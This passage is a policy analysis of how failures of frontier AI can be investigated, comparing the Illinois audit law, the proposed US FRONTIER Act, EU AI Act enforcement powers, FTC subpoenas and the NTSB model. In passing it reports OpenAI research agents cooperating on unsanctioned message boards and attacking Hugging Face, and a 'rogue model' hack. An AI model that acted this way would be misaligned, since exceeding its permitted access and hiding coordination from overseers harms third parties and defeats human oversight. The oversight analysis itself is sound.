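The Act gives the auditor a right to materials but does not oblige the company to make its staff available for interviews. The company will probably let them answer questions anyway, since internal controls are hard to assess without interviews. The auditor cannot summon a reluctant engineer or take evidence under oath.

Engineers who speak to auditors are only partly protected. The Act prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to auditors. A separate amendment to the state's whistleblower law protects employees who disclose a violation of the Act in good faith, whomever they tell. An engineer would therefore be safer telling an auditor that the company had broken its own rules than that it had created a danger while following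 them.

The auditor can recommend changes to the company's policies but cannot order them, and the Act does not require the company to adopt a recommendation or explain why it has not. The auditor also cannot open an inquiry after a failure. The developer reports a critical safety incident to the state, but the Act does not require the auditor to return before the next annual audit. If an incident happened in February, the auditor might not arrive until the following winter, when some of the logs could be gone. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with reviews triggered automatically by a serious incident or a major release.

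The Act does not list refusing access among the offences that carry a civil penalty. Those offences include failing to have an independent audit, failing to publish or send a required document and failing to follow the framework. The attorney general, who alone can sue, might argue that an audit without adequate access does not meet the law's audit requirement. That reading seems reasonable, but the attorney general would have to find out about the refusal, and a court would then have to accept the argument.

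The auditor's signature may be a better source of leverage. Without the signature, the developer's report is incomplete, and failing to publish a compliant document is an offence. An auditor who cannot see enough can refuse to sign, but could then lose the client to an auditor who asks for less.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share much of the Illinois law's design, including published frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires an annual outside audit. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. In 2026 two California legislators announced a plan to set standards for independent assessments, as MLex reported in *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*.

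### The federal proposals

The June draft covered subjects from workforce training to liquid cooling. In July its sponsors turned one part of it into a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, divides developers into two tiers. Developers in the lower tier need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those in the upper tier also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge how well a developer controls catastrophic risks.

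| | Illinois Act | June draft | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Revenue over $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
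| Who checks | Any competent, independent third party | IVO licensed by CAISI | Any competent, independent third party | IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Main question | Has the company met its duties and followed its framework? | Has it complied, and is the framework good enough? | Has it followed its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Every six months | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
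| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Named penalty for refusing access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra check after an incident | No | If CAISI orders one | No | If the Commerce Department orders one |

The spending test matters because a company can train very powerful models before it earns much revenue. A developer with $100 million in revenue and several billion dollars of investors' money would be exempt from the Illinois audit but not the federal one.

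Both federal texts also address the weaknesses in Illinois's access rule. The developer must give an IVO access to staff and systems as well as documents, and must narrowly tailor its confidentiality rules. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot redact it first. The bill is less clear about the annual audit. Under one clause, the department receives a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send it an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication.

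### How independent verification organisations would work

Under the June draft, CAISI would license IVOs. The FRONTIER Act gives the job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests and methods and how it will keep them current. The plan also explains how the applicant will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.

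An IVO cannot order a correction, but within 14 days of a report the developer must tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's advice. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

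The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment after a "critical safety incident" would allow something close to an investigation. The bill's definition of such an incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, while the Illinois definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, but under the federal definition it could arguably have justified sending an IVO into OpenAI with a right to see staff and systems. The IVO would still be assessing whether the company's safeguards were adequate. It could not demand Hugging Face's server logs, because only the developer has to give access.

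The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects competition to keep standards high. Each IVO would build a track record, and no developer would want one known for slow or incompetent work. An IVO that did biased or shoddy work could also lose its licence. The threat of losing a licence is the more convincing part of this argument, because developers also have reason to avoid severe auditors, and competition for their business rewards leniency as well as speed.

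The June draft required CAISI to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An IVO that found the fault and demanded a correction could still have lost its licence if the developer did nothing. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for an IVO that identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy.

A harder problem is the meaning of "acceptable". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to weigh, for instance, faster drug discovery against a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. Technical tests can inform that judgement but cannot settle how much danger the public should accept, and it is odd to leave that question to a firm the developer has hired. The Under Secretary could narrow the IVOs'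 discretion by setting minimum requirements for their assessments.

The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. Suppose an IVO carelessly approves the safeguards on a model, which then carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage. The businesses that lost money could not sue the IVO, provided it held a licence when it made the assessment. The family of someone who died in the attack could sue, but they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal duties and the department's rules could not be guilty of such misconduct.

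Illinois offers its auditors no protection. Some is probably necessary, since few auditors could survive a claim for billions of dollars, but this shield covers negligence as well as honest error. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower shield that would avoid leaving a gap in liability and protect only auditors who followed established best practices.

### Effect on state law, and progress in Congress

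The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at. States could still regulate hospitals and other deployers, protect children and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. The June draft would have gone further by displacing any state law aimed specifically at AI model development, but only for three years.

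Rep. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, prefers uniform standards to rules that differ among fifty states, according to a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican lead sponsor. On paper, replacing state rules with federal ones would strengthen the audits, because the federal rights of access exceed those in Illinois. But the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. If the department moved slowly, only the annual compliance audit would apply in the meantime, and states could not require a deeper one.

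The Illinois Act lets the state accept compliance with future federal rules in place of its own if those rules include audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Trahan and four other members, two from each party. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative record, showed that two House committees had received the bill on the day it was introduced and listed no later action. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). If both chambers don't pass the act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In that case,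 Illinois's audits would go ahead in 2028 as planned.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. A good result supports the developer's claims about that system only if the information was accurate. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

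AAL-2 requires auditors to have more access to non-public information and to rely less on what the company tells them. It also covers risks across the whole company, which can come from models the company never releases, weak computer security or the way managers make decisions. The proposal treats this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor makes fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the proposal calls for research and pilot audits to change that.

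The Illinois Act and the federal texts do not use this scale. The Illinois audit has some of the breadth of AAL-2, since it covers internal controls and internal use, but a developer could restrict the auditor's access so much that the result would depend largely on what the developer tells the auditor. An IVO with access to staff and systems would come closer to AAL-2.

Even that would leave room for serious error. METR's investigators discovered how incomplete OpenAI's first transcripts were because they could check them against the agents' message board. A company that wanted to hide something could withhold both the transcripts and the message board.

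### Tests that governments might do themselves

Supporters of private auditors can also favor a large role for public ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, wants the US government to have its own strong measurement capability alongside the IVOs.

The case for government testers is strongest when the tests involve weapons. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, testers may need classified knowledge of what works, and their results could guide an attacker. Government scientists may already hold the necessary clearances and work in secure buildings. A private auditor would have to acquire both, and each firm that did so would be another target for thieves.

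The power to suspend a model is another reason for the government to have its own testers. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary can impose a provisional suspension quickly, but a final order requires written findings of fact. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A department with no testers of its own would have to rely for that evidence on a firm that the developer had chosen and paid.

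Public testers have limits too. They face the same hiring problem that made private auditors attractive, and the UK's AISI has shown that a government test can go wrong and affect real people. They may also learn less if companies expect the results to reach a regulator. The June draft tried to reassure companies by barring governments from regulating them using information the companies had shared with CAISI. This might encourage candour, but it could also prevent officials from acting on what they had learned about a danger.

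The FRONTIER Act gives officials no express right to test a model directly. The Under Secretary can order an IVO to repeat an assessment and can inspect the evidence behind it. CAISI would still need the developer's consent to access the model directly.

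## Regulators that can compel access

If outsiders can investigate only by invitation, they may never see the worst cases. The developers that admitted METR in 2026 had some reason to expect a fair report, but a developer that had ignored its own engineers' warnings or misled the public about a failure would have good reason to keep outsiders away. A regulator with compulsory power can open an inquiry against a company's wishes, set the questions and the dates, and punish refusal. It could have asked OpenAI who approved the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face and what staff did once they noticed. OpenAI's agreement with METR left out both questions. A regulator also has less reason to soften its report, because it does not need the next company's goodwill.

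The EU's attempt to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried officials, gives this argument some support. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share the model. Before that agreement, a European Commission spokesperson had said the Commission would secure access if necessary once its new powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The prospect of those powers may have helped persuade Anthropic before the Commission could use them.

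Compelling access also has drawbacks. Fear of a fine makes a company and its engineers more guarded. A legal demand produces only what the regulator knows to ask for, and someone still has to check the answer. The threat of a fine would not by itself have revealed the gaps in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts.

### Requests for information

The European Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act are among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). They cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers to document these models. If a model is advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, its developer must also assess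 and reduce that risk.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. But WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A case would normally begin with a request for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91*, part of its online edition of the amended Act, allows the Commission to request the documentation that a developer must keep and any further information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

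In the hospital's case, the Commission might use such a request to obtain the developer's change history and its tests of the updated model. Article 91 applies only to "providers" of models, the Act's term for the companies that develop and market them, so the Commission could not use it to get records from the software firm, the hospital or a cloud host that had no part in developing the model. The article also does not let the Commission summon an engineer and question her under oath. Each request must serve to assess compliance, so the Commission can ask why a model failed only if the answer might show whether the developer met its duties.

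### Access to the model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the information gathered so far is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. A formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt the Office to investigate a systemic risk.

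Article 92 describes access as being through APIs, which are software interfaces for sending requests to a model, or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the Commission may demand the model weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. For instance, evaluators could stop an agent mid-task, change one piece of evidence it had seen and watch what it did next. The access can extend to everything available to the developer's own employees.

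METR's investigators could not run OpenAI's encrypted research model. The regulation requires developers to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. Encryption would therefore probably not excuse refusing access, if the Act applied to the model at all.

The access requested must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the tools, components, conditions and time limit. The decision may also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Without such a minimum, a developer could formally comply but provide a connection too slow or limited to run enough tests.

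The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the test prompts might work out what the evaluators suspected and prepare its defence, or adjust the model before the next round. With logging off, only the evaluators would have a record of their tests, and they would need to keep a good one because the developer can challenge the results.

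These rights may give the Commission less access when another company, such as AWS, hosts the model, because a developer cannot grant access it does not have. The Commission could test the same weights on the developer's own computers, but might then miss a fault in the host's software, such as the routing errors that affected Claude in 2025.

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory examination with complete access than it did from METR's voluntary one.

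### Corrections, fines and the company's defence

Once the Commission has found a problem, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer may offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Although *Article 93* uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

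The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, fail to answer a request for information, mislead the Commission, withhold access to a model or fail to take a measure the Commission has requested. The text sets the same ceiling for all of these, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for refusing information or access. The difference matters to the case for compulsion because a company with a serious violation to hide might sensibly refuse if the fine for refusing were a third of the fine for the violation.

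In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Imposing a fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the other documents on the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not share them with the developer. Neither the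 developer nor these outside experts can see the internal documents of the Commission or other authorities. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These rights slow enforcement but probably make its findings more accurate. An engineer at the company may know, for example, that a log entry the evaluators found suspicious came from a routine system reset. OpenAI could also comment on METR's drafts, but under the EU procedure a company's objections go into a formal record, and a court can later check how the Commission dealt with them.

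### Where inspectors may enter

The Commission's powers over models do not include a right to enter premises. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention one, and the implementing regulation adds none, so inspectors cannot use these provisions to copy servers or question staff at a developer's office.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introduced on-site inspections by the AI Office for certain AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots, but not for models. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT seems to fit the first category because OpenAI builds it on its own models. The triage assistant does not, because different companies developed the model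 and the assistant.

For these systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the AI Office powers that Agence Europe, a news agency, compared during the negotiations to those in competition law:

| Power of the AI Office | Over general-purpose models | Over the AI systems it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes, by formal decision; a company may decline a "simple request" |
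| Question staff | No express power | Yes, during an inspection, and record the answers |
| Obtain technical access | Yes, including weights and hosting infrastructure | Access to the system and explanations of it; source code if other checks prove insufficient |
| Enter and seal premises | No | Yes, but only premises in the EU |
| Order records kept | No express power | Yes |
| Appoint outside experts | Yes | Yes, including auditors |

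If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help and can call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

The AI Office can demand a model's weights, but its powers over models do not allow it to enter the building where the developer keeps its internal emails. It can enter a European office to investigate a chatbot, but a US developer may do little of its research there. The powers over models also do not expressly include ordering a developer to preserve records. Interim measures might allow such an order, but the Commission would first have to show a likely violation, and the records it needed for that might be the ones at risk of being lost.

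### Only requests so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had used only its power to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Under Article 75a, a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a developer would be unwise to assume from the title that answering is optional.

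In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a Euronews report, explains that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission may therefore learn about safeguards that METR had no permission to assess.

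The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. In September, another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

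The slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases that these discussions don't resolve. Christoph finds a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

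Whether the AI Act applies at all is disputed, and this could matter more than the pace. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act applies. Stanciuc's account includes the opposite argument, that the attacks could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument has some merit, because a developer that waits until release to assess a dangerous model may be too late, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But if the exemption covers such tests, the Commission's powers do not cover the failures that led to the first serious use of those powers. The power to withdraw a model from the market would also achieve little against a research model that was never on the market.

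### Who would act for the German hospital

The Act puts most AI applications under national authorities. It imposes its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI with a use on a list of sensitive ones. Emergency patient triage is on the list, so the hospital's assistant would probably count as high-risk.

Under *Article 74* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), national authorities can demand full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data its maker used to train and test it. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, also lets them make unannounced inspections, enter business premises and buy samples under a false identity. An inspector might pose as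 a clinic, sign up for the triage assistant and test it on sepsis cases.

The German authority that would send the inspector depends on what kind of product the assistant is. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal agency that regulates energy and telecoms networks, became Germany's market surveillance authority for the AI Act on 29 July 2026. Bundesgesetzblatt's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz*, the German implementing law, makes it responsible unless the law provides otherwise. But Article 74 of the AI Act assigns AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products, unless a member state chooses another. The triage assistant is probably a medical device, as software that guides treatment decisions often is. If so, the authority of the German state where the software firm is based would normally inspect the firm, and the Federal Institute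 for Drugs and Medical Devices would assess the reported incident.

If a hospital is public, yet another authority could be involved. The industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) criticised the government's draft implementing law for letting each state choose the authorities that supervise its public bodies, and warned of fragmented enforcement.

None of these German bodies has direct power over the US developer's model under the AI Act, but Article 75 lets them request access through the AI Office. A national authority can apply if it has made all appropriate efforts to get information about the model and still lacks what it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system. The AI Office must then enforce access and pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. This could give a German inspector parts of the developer's change history that the inspector would otherwise be unlikely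 to see.

The inspector would have to wait to use it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If the assistant missed sepsis today, the German authorities would have to rely mainly on medical-device law, which would let them inspect the software firm. The 30-day procedure exists to establish whether a high-risk system breaks the AI Act, and most of the relevant rules do not yet apply.

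The software firm could also complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The Act gives this right to companies that build on a model, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them. Developers must give these companies documentation about the model and keep it up to date. If the developer changed the model without updating the documentation, the complaint might succeed. But if it announced the change in a notice that nobody at the firm read, the Commission might find no violation and close the case without learning why the model missed sepsis.

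### Subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

US authorities have relied on older, more general laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

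Unlike the AI Office in its oversight of models, the FTC can make individuals testify under oath. It can also demand relevant evidence from anyone likely to hold it, which could include a cloud host or Hugging Face. If someone refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC can demand a wide range of evidence, but it does so for a narrower purpose, which is to find unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC might therefore compare OpenAI's public promises about safety with its internal records, and ask whether managers knew that the promises were false. It has less reason to find out why hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack. The FTC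 must also by law keep most of the material it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless it brings a case or agrees to a settlement.

California chose to sue OpenAI, alleging in its complaint of 16 November that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A lawsuit opens the way to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state can also seek evidence from third parties. The claim of foreseeability makes OpenAI's decisions central to the case, so California's lawyers have good reason to ask who knew about the unsanctioned message boards that the company's agents had been using since May.

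Discovery is slow, however, and each side looks for evidence that helps it win rather than evidence that serves the public. A judge may seal confidential technical material, and a settlement could end the case before anyone presents the evidence in open court. The lawsuit may also make OpenAI slower to invite outside investigators again.

A House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* on 23 July. This bill and the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act are meant to stop harm while it is happening, which neither a subpoena nor a lawsuit does quickly.

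Investigators still need to explain the failure after a shutdown, and a badly designed shutdown could make that harder, as OpenAI's encryption of its research model did. An order to suspend a model should therefore also require the company to keep a secure copy that investigators can run.

### Whether regulators have the people

The legal power to demand records such as transcripts is of little use to a regulator that cannot interpret them, and governments find it hard to hire people who can. The FTC's inquiry therefore only partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's complaint that no federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise.

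The EU also has few staff for this work. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. In July, another article in The Next Web reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the current unit's size. The AI Office is growing, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the Digital Omnibus has also given it a new set of AI systems to supervise.

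With these resources, a regulator could not closely supervise every developer, but it could seriously investigate one failure. Three outsiders produced METR's report on the Hugging Face attack in about four weeks, though with a lot of help from OpenAI. A regulator facing an uncooperative company would need more time and more people, though perhaps a dozen rather than hundreds. A unit of 40 could manage one or two such inquiries at once if it put other work aside.

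Supporters of public regulation reply that the regulator can bring in outside experts. The Commission can appoint them to carry out an evaluation, choosing them from the Act's scientific panel, from a standing list or through a public tender. They would use the Commission's rights of access. An expert from METR, for example, could examine OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI could not redact her report to the Commission. Arnold and Llerena want something close to this for the United States.

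Finding experts who are both capable and independent is difficult. The Commission must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company. It must also consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission itself. METR's agreements with four developers in 2026 could therefore count against its staff. Under the regulation, such ties do not automatically exclude a candidate, but a developer may object to an appointment.

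If the Commission applies the test strictly, it will lose many of the people who have investigated an advanced model from the inside. University researchers may have fewer ties to the industry, but also less practice with its internal systems. A lenient approach would give the Commission better evaluators, but a developer facing a large fine would probably challenge their findings by citing their past contracts, especially those with its competitors. The Commission could reduce the problem by pairing experienced evaluators with academics who have no such contracts and having its own staff repeat the most important tests.

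## An investigation board separate from the regulator

A regulator that investigates a failure may find that its own decisions contributed to it. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. A full inquiry would ask whether the threshold was sensible and whether officials had read it correctly, which those officials are poorly placed to judge. The UK's AISI faced a similar difficulty when it reported on a test that it had left connected to the internet.

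Supporters of a separate board want causes to be investigated by a permanent body that writes no rules and imposes no fines. The board could fault both the company and the regulator in the same report. Supporters also expect witnesses to tell the board more than they would tell an enforcer. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same witness would have told a prosecutor. The argument rests mainly on long experience in transport.

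### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it a separate agency in 1974, reasoning that no agency could do such work properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*). The department regulates transport, so an accident may expose the department's own mistakes.

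In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and traced this to inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. It also found that ineffective audits and enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, had contributed. The FAA would have had to reach that conclusion about itself if it had investigated alone.

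"No-blame" is a slightly misleading name for this kind of inquiry, because the NTSB says plainly who failed to do what. It does not decide whether anyone broke the law or owes compensation.

The NTSB can legally compel evidence. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, it can hold hearings, take testimony under oath and subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the NTSB can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Federal law also lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site, inspect records and examine or test any relevant part. The NTSB alone decides what tests to run, who runs them and who may watch. METR's investigators at OpenAI had no comparable rights and could not run the model behind most of the attack.

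The law also limits a company's control over publication. Most records the NTSB receives are open to the public on request. Trade secrets have more protection, but the U.S. Code allows the NTSB to publish them to protect health and safety after the owner has had a chance to comment.

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every engine and control system, so under what it calls the party system, it invites organisations whose staff, products or operations were involved in an accident to supply technical experts. These parties typically include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and the FAA has a right to take part. Their experts work in groups under an NTSB investigator, see the facts as they emerge and may propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages cannot take part. Parties must keep the evidence confidential until the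 NTSB releases it. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed the door-panel inquiry with reporters.

A manufacturer that expects to be sued has an interest in steering such an inquiry, and it sees the evidence well before the victims do. The main safeguard, apart from the NTSB's control of the analysis, is that the parties have opposing interests. A pilots' union, for example, will closely examine a manufacturer's claim that the crew made a mistake. The same safeguard could work in the German hospital's case, because the developer, the cloud host, the software firm and the hospital would each have reason to find gaps in the others' accounts. It would have been weaker at OpenAI, which ran the test, made the models and held most of the records, because Hugging Face would have been the only obvious party with opposing interests.

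Federal law bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for the NTSB to state a probable cause without also deciding who pays.

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives, but it may reject them. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed since 1967. In 2025 it closed 113 with an acceptable response and 12 with an unacceptable one. These figures leave out open recommendations, which may include some of the most expensive or contentious.

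A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair said the system could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

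### The inquiry into the Microsoft break-in

The closest precedent in cloud computing is the US Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to examine major cyber incidents, and it began work the next year. Its members were senior officials and private security experts. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and could not issue subpoenas. In August 2023 the department's secretary asked it to examine a break-in at Microsoft, and the board published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in spring 2024.

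In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers had a stolen signing key, which let them forge tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them altogether after the process led to a major outage. It had no alert to tell staff that a key was too old. Because of a separate flaw, tokens signed with the consumer key also opened business and government mailboxes.

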